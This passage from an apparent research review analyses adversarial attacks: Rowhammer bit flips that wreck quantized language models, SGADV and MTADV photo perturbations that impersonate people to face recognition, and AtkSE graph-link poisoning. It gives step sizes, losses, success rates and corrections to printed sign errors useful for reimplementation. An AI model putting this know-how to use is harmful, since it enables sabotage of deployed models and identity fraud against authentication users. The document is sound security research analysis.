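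An owner could keep a sensitive proportion of the training data secret by training on a subset in which that proportion matches a publicly known figure, though this leaves less data to learn from. The owner could also change the temperature at which the model generates text, which distorts the attacker's counts, but Huang and colleagues warn that this may fail if the attacker knows the usual temperature.

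### A known architecture

The attacker in *Invisible Hands* uses the victim's architecture to decide which bits of its weights to flip. The paper assumes that the attacker can reach the memory that holds the weights, which knowing the architecture doesn't help them do.

This is a demanding assumption, because the attacker has to run programs on hardware that shares memory with the victim, as can happen in a cloud data center. They also have to locate the weights in that memory and flip particular bits without write permission. The paper points to Rowhammer, a known hardware fault in which heavy use of one row of memory cells disturbs the cells next to it. It cites earlier work showing that Rowhammer is practical on graphics processors, the chips that usually run language models.

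An attacker with that access needs to do very little damage. The researchers chose the bits offline, using a public model and a public set of science questions, then measured the effect on models that store each weight in 4 bits, a common way to save memory. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Bits flipped | MMLU before | MMLU after |
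|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 39.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 41.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12 | 50.1% | 23.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 56.9% | 22.9% |

The same flips also ruined the models' ability to predict ordinary text. Four different public datasets led the search to nearly the same bits, so an attacker doesn't need to know what the victim model is used for. The search needs only about half as much memory as earlier methods, which compute gradients.

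The attacker also needed the test questions to make a model give a particular wrong answer. With them, the researchers used 2 to 10 flips to make three models choose option C on at least 90% of questions.

The claim that the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights has weaker support. The search uses a public model's weights to find which bits matter. The researchers argue that the same locations stay vulnerable after fine-tuning, so an attacker could reuse them on a private descendant of that model. Their experiments show that the damage carries over from one task to another, but they report no test on a victim whose weights differ from those of the model they searched. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so the argument is plausible for a close descendant. It is much less plausible for a model that a company trained from scratch using a published design, because the important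 weights could be in different places.

An owner can run the same search on their own model and protect the weights it finds. When the researchers did this for Mistral 7B, the attack needed more flips after each round of protection.

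## What is SGADV and how does it work?

SGADV, short for Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack, makes slight changes to one person's photo so that a face recognition system accepts it as a photo of someone else. The attacker has a photo of the person they want to impersonate (the target) and the network that compares faces, including its weights. They don't have the photo the target enrolled in the system's database.

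Wang and colleagues consider this more realistic than full access, because trained face recognition networks are free to download and photos of most people are easy to find online. They suggest that an attacker without the network could train a surrogate, but all their experiments use the victim's own network. Some authors would therefore call the attack white-box. HdM Stuttgart's *Digital Attack* (2020), for example, uses that term for gradient attacks by someone who has the model.

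### How the system decides

The network turns each photo into an embedding of 512 numbers, and is trained so that embeddings of the same person point in similar directions. When someone tries to log in, the system measures the distance between the new photo's embedding and the enrolled one, and accepts the photo if the distance is at or below a threshold. *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network* (2018) explains that the decision depends on this cosine distance rather than on a probability for each category. Attacks designed for classifiers therefore need some adjustment before they work on face recognition.

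Wang and colleagues scale the distance to run from 0 to 1:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

Two embeddings that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 0.5.

They set the threshold for each of the two networks they attacked at the equal error rate, the point where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects genuine users. The threshold was 0.2967 for FaceNet, with an error rate of 1.20%, and 0.4146 for InsightFace, with an error rate of 6.23%. A stranger with an unaltered photo would get past InsightFace about one time in 16, so an attack is only useful if it succeeds much more often than that.

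A real system would probably require a closer match than InsightFace's threshold, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.17. Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019), who developed another attack on face recognition, required 0.28 for ArcFace, a network of the same type. At that threshold, ArcFace accepts 0.1% of strangers. SGADV would probably succeed less often at the stricter threshold, but the system would also reject more genuine users.

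### Moving toward the target

SGADV's loss is the distance between the embedding of the altered photo and the embedding of the attacker's photo of the target. The attack lowers it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

new image = clip(current image − 0.001 × sign(gradient of the distance))

The attack starts by adding a random amount between −0.03 and 0.03 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Clipping keeps every value within 0.03 of its original in the photo, or about 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

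Suppose a pixel value is 0.500 in the original and the random start raises it to 0.512. The gradient is positive, which means a higher value would increase the distance, so the attack lowers the value to 0.511. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches its lower limit of 0.470 after 42 steps and stays there. A color photo of 250 by 250 pixels has 187,500 such values.

The attack runs for at most 1,000 steps. It stops early if none of the last five steps changed the distance by more than 0.0001, because further steps would gain almost nothing. It also stops early if at least two of the last five steps did not reduce the distance, which suggests that the image is moving back and forth around a minimum.

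The central idea of SGADV is that none of these rules uses the acceptance threshold. An ordinary attack stops once the system accepts the altered photo as a match for the attacker's photo of the target. The altered photo is then just inside the threshold, and a different photo of the same person may well be too far away to match. SGADV keeps going until the altered photo is as close to the target as it can get. The system then treats it much like a real photo of the target, which should match whatever photo the target enrolled.

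### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues chose 158 celebrities with ten photos each and paired every photo with one of a different person to make 1,580 altered photos. In the white-box test, the system had enrolled the same photo that the attacker used. In the gray-box test, they compared each altered photo with the target's nine other photos, for a total of 14,220 comparisons.

The SGADV paper compares its attack with four older ones. FGSM takes a single large step, and PGD takes 40 small ones. DeepFool looks for a small change that just crosses the decision boundary. The Carlini and Wagner attack (CW) also looks for such a change, but it searches more thoroughly and is far slower. The distances in the table are between the altered photo and the attacker's photo of the target.

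| Attack | FaceNet, white-box | FaceNet, gray-box | FaceNet distance | InsightFace, white-box | InsightFace, gray-box | InsightFace distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.04% | 22.71% | 0.2922 | 73.10% | 29.11% | 0.3844 |
| DeepFool | 100% | 11.72% | 0.2942 | 100% | 11.19% | 0.4128 |
| CW | 100% | 10.72% | 0.2965 | 100% | 10.58% | 0.4144 |
| PGD | 100% | 17.28% | 0.2834 | 100% | 15.15% | 0.4056 |
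| SGADV | 100% | 98.74% | 0.0032 | 100% | 93.23% | 0.0665 |

Three of the older attacks always worked when the enrolled photo was the one the attacker had, but rarely worked when it wasn't. This is because their distances all ended just under the thresholds of 0.2967 and 0.4146. FGSM was the worst attack in the white-box test but the best of the four in the gray-box test. It can't stop at the threshold, so the distances for some of its photos were probably well below it.

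SGADV took an average of 2.86 seconds per photo on FaceNet and 4.23 on InsightFace, compared with 0.72 and 0.52 for PGD. If a step takes about as long in both attacks, SGADV usually stopped after a few hundred steps, well short of its limit. Gray-box success stayed between 98.1% and 98.7% for source photos from 112 to 1,000 pixels square.

SGADV's extra progress came with a larger change to the photo. For FaceNet, its photos scored 0.855 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.867 for PGD and 0.999 for CW. Wang and colleagues describe changes within the 0.03 limit as visually negligible, but they judged this from sample images and automatic scores and did not ask viewers. They also fed the altered files straight to the network, so the results don't cover a system that takes its own picture of the person at the door, although other researchers had already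 fooled face recognition with patterned eyeglass frames.

An earlier gray-box attack called A³GN had a similar success rate (98.96%) on different data. It trains a network to generate the altered faces and needs at least five photos of each target, while SGADV needs only one photo and no training.

### Testing the paper's estimate

Wang and colleagues derive a formula for how often each kind of attack should succeed in the gray-box setting. Let τ be the threshold and ℓ the distance that remains between the altered photo and the attacker's photo of the target. The attacker's photo and the enrolled photo show the same person, so they should be at most τ apart. By the triangle inequality, which holds that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, the altered photo is then at most τ + ℓ from the enrolled one. If every distance from zero to that maximum is equally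 likely,

chance of success = τ ÷ (τ + ℓ)

An ordinary attack leaves ℓ close to τ, so its chance of success should be about 50%, but the observed rates were far lower, from 10.6% to 29.1%. For SGADV on FaceNet, the formula gives 0.2967 ÷ 0.2999, or 98.9%, very close to the observed 98.74%. On InsightFace it gives 86.2%, seven points too low.

*A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a third test, using SGADV on a newer network, CurricularFace. The next table compares the formula with a simpler prediction, 100% minus the equal error rate. It also includes a version of the formula that uses angles, for reasons explained below.

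| Network | Paper's formula | Formula with angles | 100% minus equal error rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 98.9% | 91% | 98.8% | 98.74% |
| InsightFace | 86.2% | 73% | 93.8% | 93.23% |
| CurricularFace | 84.2% | 71% | 95.6% | 94.86% |

The simpler prediction is within a percentage point every time. Wang and colleagues noticed that the success rate and the equal error rate add up to almost 100%. If the altered photo is nearly indistinguishable from the target's photo, the system should reject it about as often as it rejects a genuine photo of the target, which is what the equal error rate measures. The formula leaves out these ordinary rejections because it is based on the assumption that two photos of one person always match, so its success on FaceNet looks like a coincidence.

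The derivation also wrongly relies on the triangle inequality, which cosine distance doesn't obey. For example, if three embeddings lie at 0°, 60° and 120°, each neighboring pair has a distance of 0.25, but the outer two have a distance of 0.75, more than the 0.50 that the inequality would allow. On FaceNet, two embeddings that are each at the threshold distance from a third can be 0.83 apart, whereas the inequality would limit them to 0.59.

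Angles do obey the inequality, but converting the distances to angles and applying the same formula makes the predictions worse. The main problem is therefore the assumption that all distances up to the maximum are equally likely.

A more plausible assumption is that the altered photo and the enrolled photo differ from the target's photo in unrelated ways. In a space of 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and if they are exactly perpendicular the cosine similarities multiply:

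similarity of altered and enrolled = similarity of altered and target × similarity of target and enrolled

FaceNet accepts a similarity of 0.407 or more. A photo altered by PGD has a similarity of 0.433 to the target's photo, so the enrolled photo would need a similarity of 0.94 to the target's photo, which two separate photos of a person would seldom reach. With SGADV, the altered photo's similarity is 0.994, so the enrolled photo needs only 0.409, barely above the threshold for any genuine photo. This explains why ordinary attacks fall so far short of 50% and why SGADV comes so close to the limit set by the equal error rate.

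By the same reasoning, CW should almost never succeed in the gray-box test, because it stops right at the threshold. Yet its success rate was between 10.5% and 10.8% on all three networks, possibly because the averages include the attacker's own photo of the target, which would add one certain success in ten. The formula for the success rate averages over all of a person's photos, although the description of the test mentions only the other nine. If all ten did count, CW's rate on the other nine would be below 1%. SGADV's would fall only slightly, to 98.6% on FaceNet and 92.5% on InsightFace.

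### Was the comparison fair?

PGD had 40 steps of 0.001, too few to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, while SGADV had up to 1,000 steps. More steps would not have helped PGD, though, because of the loss that Wang and colleagues gave it.

Face authentication has no class labels, so they designed a substitute loss for all four older attacks. It treats the distance d as if it determined a probability of acceptance:

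loss = −log((1 − d) ÷ (1 − τ)) when d is above τ, and 0 otherwise

On FaceNet, the loss is 0.34 at a distance of 0.50 and 0.08 at 0.35. It is zero at and below the threshold, so the gradient is zero too and the photo stops changing. In the paper on CurricularFace, Wang and colleagues plot PGD's distance against the number of steps, and the distance levels off just below the threshold however long the attack runs.

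The older attacks therefore failed partly because of the loss the researchers chose for them. An attacker could fix that loss by using a much lower threshold in it, say 0.01. Above that point, the substitute loss and SGADV's loss rise and fall together. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with enough steps it would make the same moves as SGADV. The table of results is good evidence that an attacker who doesn't know the enrolled photo shouldn't stop at the threshold, but weak evidence that SGADV is a better algorithm than PGD, since SGADV is PGD with a different loss and different stopping rules.

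Lin, Lucas and colleagues also found that the choice of loss matters. In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, they report that Auto-PGD, a version of PGD, attacked classifiers more successfully when they gave it a loss closer to the attacker's goal.

### A sign error in the printed algorithm

The algorithm printed in the paper has a plus sign where the update above has a minus. A plus sign suits attacks designed to raise a loss, such as the basic forms of FGSM and PGD, but SGADV is designed to reduce the photo's distance from the target. A plus sign would increase that distance at every step, and the rule about failed steps would end the attack almost at once.

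The paper also prints the distance as half the cosine similarity plus a half, which gives 1 for identical photos. If the code used this as its loss, the plus sign in the update would be right, because raising the similarity brings the photo closer to the target. But the rule about failed steps is written for a loss that should fall, so it would stop the attack while it was making progress, and the printed method doesn't work under this reading either.

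The reported distances of 0.0032 and 0.0665 show that the experiments did move toward the target, so the errors are probably in the write-up. Both formulas appear unchanged in the later paper. For anyone rebuilding SGADV, the public code is a safer source for the signs. According to Wang and colleagues' guide to the code, the objective function is in gradient_descent_base.py, in a folder derived from Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks.

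The successor's code includes scripts for the four older attacks, so rerunning the comparison with a better loss would be fairly easy. But the InsightFace network that Wang and colleagues supply with the code was trained on a different set of faces from the network in the SGADV paper, so a rerun may not reproduce the original figures.

### MTADV, the successor

The later paper's main subject is MTADV, a multi-task adversarial attack. It extends SGADV to several people or several networks at once by adding up the distances:

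loss = sum, over all networks and all targets, of distance ÷ that network's threshold

Dividing by the threshold keeps a network with a loose threshold from dominating the total. With one network and one target, MTADV's loss is SGADV's loss times a constant, and the two attacks perform almost identically. On CurricularFace, MTADV succeeded in 94.88% of gray-box comparisons and SGADV in 94.86%.

Wang and colleagues say that in theory this rate can't be improved, because only the system's own errors remain. That is probably true for an attacker with one photo of the target. An attacker with several photos could use MTADV's loss to aim at a point between them, which might match an unseen photo more often than any single photo does.

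The same loss can produce a photo that matches two different people, who could then share a passport. Gray-box success was 88.51% on FaceNet, 89.96% on InsightFace and 91.83% on CurricularFace, and white-box success was 100% on all three. One photo can match both people because, if the embeddings of two unrelated people are at right angles, the point halfway between them is 45° from each, at a distance of 0.146. MTADV reached an average distance of 0.1445 on FaceNet, well below the match threshold of 0.2967.

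By the same calculation, one image could match at most about six unrelated people at FaceNet's threshold, but 34 at InsightFace's looser one. The results of a more ambitious test fit this pattern. The researchers built a single "average face" from photos of 50 people and tried it on 108 others. At best, it matched 39.44% of them on InsightFace, 24.17% on CurricularFace and 7.31% on FaceNet. These rates are well above the networks' equal error rates, but the results varied a lot with the set of faces, and in one FaceNet test the image matched nobody.

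MTADV can also fool two networks with one photo, with gray-box success rates between 91.70% and 94.02%. The attacker has the gradients of both networks, so this isn't transfer in the usual sense, though Wang and colleagues call it a transferable attack. Attacking without access to the victim's network is much harder. Li, Yin and colleagues (2023) report that earlier attacks of that kind succeeded less than 50% of the time, on average, against commercial face recognition services.

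Tightening the threshold is not a practical defense. An altered photo that closely resembles the target's own is accepted about as often as a genuine one, and Wang and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to stop MTADV would also reject many genuine users. Cleaning the photo before it reaches the network works better. The researchers tested two ways of doing this: PIN, which uses an auto-encoder, and DiffPure, which adds noise to the photo and then removes it with an image-generating model.

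| Defense | Equal error rate | SGADV | MTADV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 100% | – |
| PIN | 10.31% | 19.71% | 94.97% |
| DiffPure | 5.00% | 5.00% | 98.40% |

Against DiffPure, SGADV succeeded no more often than a stranger using an unaltered photo. MTADV made the attack work again by treating the defense as a second network to fool, which requires the attacker to know which defense is in use and have a copy of it. Both defenses also raised the rejection rate for honest users from 0.35% to 5% or more. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024) describes a newer defense that combines a smoothing filter with a model like DiffPure's. The paper, whose code was released from the same GitHub account as SGADV's, reports that this defense outperforms DiffPure and better resists attackers who adapt to it.

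## What is AtkSE and how does it work?

AtkSE, short for Attacking by Shrinking Errors, adds and removes links in a graph so that a graph neural network trained on that graph misclassifies as many nodes as possible. The attacker knows the graph, the nodes' features and the training labels. They don't know the victim model's architecture or weights and can't query it, so they use a surrogate model to choose which links to change. Liu and colleagues built AtkSE by correcting three errors in how an earlier attack, Metattack, uses gradients.

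### How a graph neural network uses links

A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbors. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. The task is to predict each paper's topic. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common design, each layer blends a node's features with its neighbors' and multiplies the result by learned weights. With two layers, a node's classification can draw on information from nodes up to two links away.

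Links help with prediction because papers mostly cite others on the same topic. But they also let an attacker change the prediction for a paper without touching that paper, by adding a false link nearby.

The network reads the links from the adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node. An entry is 1 if the nodes for its row and column are linked and 0 if they aren't. In the tests of Metattack and AtkSE, 10% of the nodes had labels for training, and the victim had to classify the other 90%.

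### Metattack

A poisoning attacker has to predict how a changed link will affect a model that the owner hasn't trained yet. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, solved this by training a surrogate for 100 steps and then tracing the final loss back through all 100 steps to the adjacency matrix. The result, called a meta-gradient, estimates how the loss after training would respond to a small change in each entry. Metattack turns it into a score for every pair of nodes:

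score = (1 − 2 × entry) × meta-gradient

The bracket equals 1 for a missing link and −1 for an existing one, because removing a link lowers its entry. Metattack flips the link with the highest score, trains a new surrogate on the changed graph and repeats until it uses up its budget. It skips any change that would leave a node with no links or noticeably change how many links nodes typically have.

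The attacker wants to cause errors on the unlabeled nodes but doesn't have their labels. In Meta-Self, the stronger version of Metattack, the attacker trains a model on the original graph and treats its predictions for the missing labels as correct. The weaker version, Meta-Train, uses only the known labels. Across all the datasets and victim models, Meta-Self did only slightly worse than the same attack with every true label. But on Cora-ML, a citation network, it did better. By changing 5% of the links, Meta-Self raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%, while the attack with true labels raised it to 21.0%.

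On Citeseer, another citation network, changing 5% of the links made two graph networks less accurate than a simple model that ignored links.

About 71% of Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML were new links between papers on different topics. DICE, a simpler attack, also uses all the true labels to add random links between classes and remove random links within them. It raised the error rate only to 18.0%, so the choice of links matters a great deal. Zügner and Günnemann could not explain what made Metattack's choices so harmful.

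They did find that the damage happens during training. A model trained on the original graph lost little accuracy when tested on a graph with 25% of its links changed, but a model trained on the changed graph did badly even on the original.

The attacker in these tests can see every node and change links anywhere, which few real attackers could do. Xu and colleagues give link farms and networks of fake accounts as practical examples of link changes, but people who run fake accounts can mostly change only their own links. Zügner and Günnemann tried an attacker who saw only 30% of the nodes. In that test, changing 10% of the links raised the GCN's error rate to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but only from 28.5% to 28.7% on Citeseer.

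### The gradient changes while a link flips

A link is either present or absent, so its entry in the adjacency matrix can only change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Metattack computes the gradient at the current value and in effect treats it as constant over the whole change. The token-swap estimate for text relies on a similar assumption.

AtkSE instead sets the entry to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in turn, computes the gradient at each value and averages the five results. As a made-up example, suppose the attacker is considering two missing links. Link A's gradient falls steadily from 0.010 to 0 as the entry rises, while link B's stays at 0.006.

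| Link | At 0 | At 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 1.0 | AtkSE's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Metattack's rule compares 0.010 for A with 0.006 for B and picks A. AtkSE compares 0.004 for A with 0.006 for B and picks B. B is the better choice because adding it would raise the loss by 0.006, while adding A would raise it by 0.005.

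AtkSE's figure for A is a little low because its five points include the end of the jump but not the start. Five evenly spaced midpoints, from 0.1 to 0.9, would have given exactly 0.005 here for the same amount of work.

An earlier method, IG-Attack, also averaged the gradient over a jump, but it did so for every pair of nodes. Liu and colleagues say this limited it to evasion attacks on small graphs. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and therefore about 3.9 million pairs. AtkSE uses the ordinary gradient to shortlist 64 candidates and computes the average only for those.

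It also tests 16 candidates at once, setting all their entries to 0.2, then to 0.4 and so on. Four batches at five points each take 20 passes through the surrogate. Testing every pair on Cora-ML in the same way would take about 1.2 million passes, and the attacker would have to repeat them for each of the 399 links that make up 5% of the total.

Candidate links in the same batch can distort each other's gradients if they share a node. Even if the 16 links were random, about one batch in six on Cora-ML would contain two that share a node, although Liu and colleagues consider this very unlikely because there are so many pairs to choose from. Shortlisted links probably overlap more often than random ones, since a node with an unusually large gradient can appear in several of them, but the distortion may still be small.

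An attacker could also avoid the approximation by running the surrogate on each of the 64 changed graphs and measuring the difference between the loss with the link and the loss without it. Adding up the gradient over the whole jump would give the same difference. These runs don't need gradients, so each takes much less computation, and the total should be similar to that of AtkSE's 20 passes. GCG checks its shortlisted token swaps in this way.

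A more serious limitation of both methods is that the surrogate's weights stay fixed while the attacker tests the candidates. The average therefore measures a link's effect on a model that has already been trained, although Zügner and Günnemann found that poisoning does most of its damage through training. AtkSE partly compensates by using the meta-gradient to choose its shortlist.

### Retrained surrogates disagree

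Training starts from random weights, so two surrogates trained on the same graph can give different gradients. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times and recorded the gradients of two links. The gradient averaged about 0.007 for the first link and about 0.004 for the second, and changing the first link did more damage. But the two links' gradient ranges overlapped, so an attacker who trained only one surrogate might have picked the wrong link.

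The obvious remedy is to train several surrogates in every round and average their gradients, which multiplies the cost. AtkSE reuses the gradients from earlier rounds instead:

running gradient = new gradient + 0.8 × previous running gradient

The previous round therefore counts 0.8 times as much as the current one, the round before that 0.64 times, and so on. After many rounds these weights add up to 5, so the newest surrogate supplies a fifth of the total. If a link's true gradient didn't change between rounds, the running gradient would be about as steady as an average over nine separate surrogates. In practice the graph changes, but only by one link per round.

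### Small changes in features shift the gradient

Gradients on links also depend on the nodes' features. On Citeseer, Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the features of two nodes and their neighbors. The noise was too small to affect what the features meant, but it made the gradient of the link between the two nodes fluctuate. A gradient that depends on such details of the surrogate is less likely to hold for the victim model.

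AtkSE makes five noisy copies of the features and averages the gradients. The researchers chose the amount of noise separately for each dataset. They didn't add noise to the links. Most pairs of nodes belong to different classes, so random links would have weakened the tendency of similar nodes to be connected.

### One round of the attack

In each round, AtkSE trains one surrogate on the current graph, averages the gradients from the five noisy copies of the graph, and adds 0.8 times the previous running gradient. It then discards edge flips that would help the victim model and shortlists the 64 strongest candidates. For each candidate, it averages the gradient as the edge's value moves between 0 and 1, then it flips the best one.

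In the printed algorithm, the noisy copies and the running gradient affect only the shortlist. The final choice among the 64 shortlisted candidates depends on a single surrogate, so an unlucky random start can still lead to the wrong link.

The printed signs are also inconsistent. The paper defines the attack loss as the negative of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, but AtkSE adds a missing link when the link's gradient is positive. Suppose adding a link would lower the probability of a node's correct label from 0.5 to 0.4. Cross-entropy would rise from 0.69 to 0.92, so the printed loss would fall from −0.69 to −0.92. The link's gradient would be negative, and AtkSE would reject a link that harms the victim.

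The error probably comes from Metattack. Zügner and Günnemann's main text has the same mismatch, but their step-by-step algorithm uses ordinary cross-entropy, which fits the rule. The code for a related attack in greatx, an open-source library of graph attacks, also combines ordinary cross-entropy with this rule. AtkSE lowered the accuracy of the models it attacked, so the experiments must have used consistent signs. Anyone reimplementing AtkSE should drop the minus sign from the loss.

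### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested AtkSE on three citation networks and on Polblogs, a network of political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election. Each attack could change 5% of the links. The victim models were a GCN and GraphSage, another type of graph neural network. The researchers ran each test ten times and reported the victim's average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

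| Dataset | Victim | No attack | Random changes | DICE | Meta-Self | AtkSE | AtkSE's lead over Meta-Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GraphSage | 80.8% | 80.7% | 80.0% | 74.9% | 73.3% | 1.6 |
| Cora | GCN | 81.7% | 81.2% | 80.9% | 75.8% | 73.7% | 2.1 |
| Cora-ML | GraphSage | 81.9% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 76.3% | 75.4% | 0.9 |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 84.0% | 82.8% | 82.5% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 2.2 |
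| Citeseer | GraphSage | 69.8% | 68.7% | 69.1% | 60.8% | 60.7% | 0.1 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 69.9% | 67.8% | 69.0% | 60.4% | 59.5% | 0.9 |
| Polblogs | GraphSage | 90.5% | 78.1% | 76.1% | 64.1% | 65.6% | −1.5 |
| Polblogs | GCN | 95.4% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 4.3 |

AtkSE was the strongest attack in seven of the eight cases. Meta-Self came second in those seven and first in the other. The researchers also tested Meta-Train and EpoAtk, a white-box attack that they adapted, and neither beat Meta-Self.

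The paper's text gives AtkSE's lead on Cora-ML with the GCN as 1.8 points, but the accuracies in its table differ by 2.2. The wrong figure seems to have carried over into the average lead, which the text gives as 1.275 points. Using 2.2 instead of 1.8, the average is 1.325.

Most of the damage comes from the method that AtkSE shares with Metattack. On Cora, for example, Metattack's Meta-Self variant cut the GCN's accuracy by 5.9 points and AtkSE cut it by 8.0.

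AtkSE's lead also depended on the victim. It averaged 2.4 points on the GCNs but only 0.3 on GraphSage, where AtkSE was clearly better than Meta-Self only on Cora and the other three differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues treat the victim's architecture as unknown, but their surrogate is a simplified GCN that differs from the GCN victim only in being linear and in its number of neurons. GraphSage is therefore the better test of an attacker who doesn't know the architecture.

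### Which corrections helped

The researchers also tested the attack with each correction removed in turn. In the next table, a higher accuracy means that removing the correction weakened the attack more. For the column on averaging over the jump, they also removed the shortlist.

| Dataset | Victim | Full AtkSE | Without averaging over the jump | Without earlier rounds | Without noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
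| Cora | GraphSage | 73.3% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 73.8% |
| Cora | GCN | 73.7% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Cora-ML | GraphSage | 75.4% | 75.2% | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 74.0% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Citeseer | GraphSage | 60.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 60.6% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 59.5% | 60.4% | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| Polblogs | GraphSage | 65.6% | 67.6% | 68.0% | 66.1% |
| Polblogs | GCN | 71.5% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 72.0% |

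Liu and colleagues rank reusing gradients from earlier rounds as the most important correction, followed by averaging over the jump and then using the noisy copies. Removing each one raised the victim's accuracy by an average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 points respectively, so the first two are nearly tied. Reusing earlier gradients also adds almost no computation, so of the three it improves the attack most for the computation it needs.

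These losses add up to 2.3 points, more than AtkSE's average lead over Meta-Self. So the corrections may work better together than separately, or the attack without any of them may be weaker than Meta-Self.

### The error AtkSE left in place

AtkSE improves the gradient of the loss but keeps the loss itself. Cross-entropy gives the largest gradients to nodes that the model already gets badly wrong. An attacker who follows these gradients spends part of the budget making those nodes more wrong, which doesn't lower accuracy any further. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with another attack, GraD, developed by five of AtkSE's six authors.

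GraD drops the logarithm from cross-entropy and uses the probability of the correct label directly. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) gives formulas for how strongly a node influences the gradient under each loss. If q is the probability of the label the attacker treats as correct, the influence is 2(1 − q) with cross-entropy and 2q(1 − q) with GraD's loss.

| State of the node | q | Pull with cross-entropy | Pull with GraD's loss |
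|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.10 |

With cross-entropy, the misclassified node affects the gradient almost twice as much as the borderline one. With GraD's loss, the borderline node affects it about five times as much as either of the others. The borderline node is also the one whose prediction a single link is most likely to change.

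### Where AtkSE stands in 2026

Peng and Xu's own attack, MetaDist, also focuses on nodes with uncertain classifications. One surrogate, the teacher, starts from the original graph and gives each unlabeled node a probability for every class instead of a single predicted label. A second surrogate, the student, trains on the changed graph, and the attacker looks for links that push the student's predictions away from the teacher's. The teacher takes one small training step per round to keep its predictions current as the graph changes.

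Peng and Xu reran the older attacks using each attack's official code, again changing 5% of the links. They tested the attacks on a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbor.

| Dataset | Victim | No attack | Meta-Self | AtkSE | GraD | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 82.75% | 75.22% | 77.15% | 69.50% | 67.23% |
| Cora | GAT | 84.35% | 80.62% | 83.62% | 79.67% | 78.59% |
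| Cora-ML | GCN | 85.62% | 80.60% | 75.40% | 79.88% | 73.77% |
| Cora-ML | GAT | 85.55% | 82.25% | 76.87% | 82.46% | 76.83% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 72.14% | 68.34% | 65.15% | 60.46% | 57.55% |
| Citeseer | GAT | 73.25% | 73.09% | 72.58% | 71.61% | 66.60% |
| Polblogs | GCN | 95.24% | 77.59% | 75.98% | 74.40% | 68.06% |
| Polblogs | GAT | 95.40% | 88.24% | 85.97% | 85.44% | 75.63% |

MetaDist was the strongest attack in all eight cases, though it beat AtkSE by only 0.04 points on Cora-ML with the GAT. AtkSE beat Meta-Self in six of the eight cases, and its average lead across all eight was 1.7 points, which broadly supports the original claim. AtkSE also did much better than GraD on Cora-ML.

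The details changed a lot, however. AtkSE was weaker than Meta-Self on Cora, where it had led by about two points in 2022. On Citeseer, Meta-Self left the GCN with 68.34% accuracy, compared with 60.4% in the earlier paper. This eight-point gap is several times larger than the lead that AtkSE's corrections produced. Peng and Xu used an ordinary two-layer GCN as the surrogate, which may explain part of the gap.

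MetaDist also did more damage than AtkSE when Peng and Xu tested both attacks on Cora and Polblogs against three models built to withstand poisoned graphs. Against one of these models, ProGNN, AtkSE cut accuracy on Polblogs from 95.62% to 93.43%, while MetaDist cut it to 85.61%.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the time and memory these attacks need. *Everything Perturbed* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced DGA, which treats links as continuous values during the search and so avoids the repeated retraining. DGA performed almost as well as the best existing attack, with about a sixth of the training time and an eleventh of the graphics memory.

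The general approach has also spread to other tasks. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses it against models that predict missing links, and *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) studies poisoned links in graphs that contain text. In *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), the attacker exploits unlearning, the removal of chosen data from a trained model, and again uses a surrogate's predictions in place of the missing labels.

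*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Metattack and its relatives find harmful links by trial and have no theory that guarantees a minimum amount of damage from a change.

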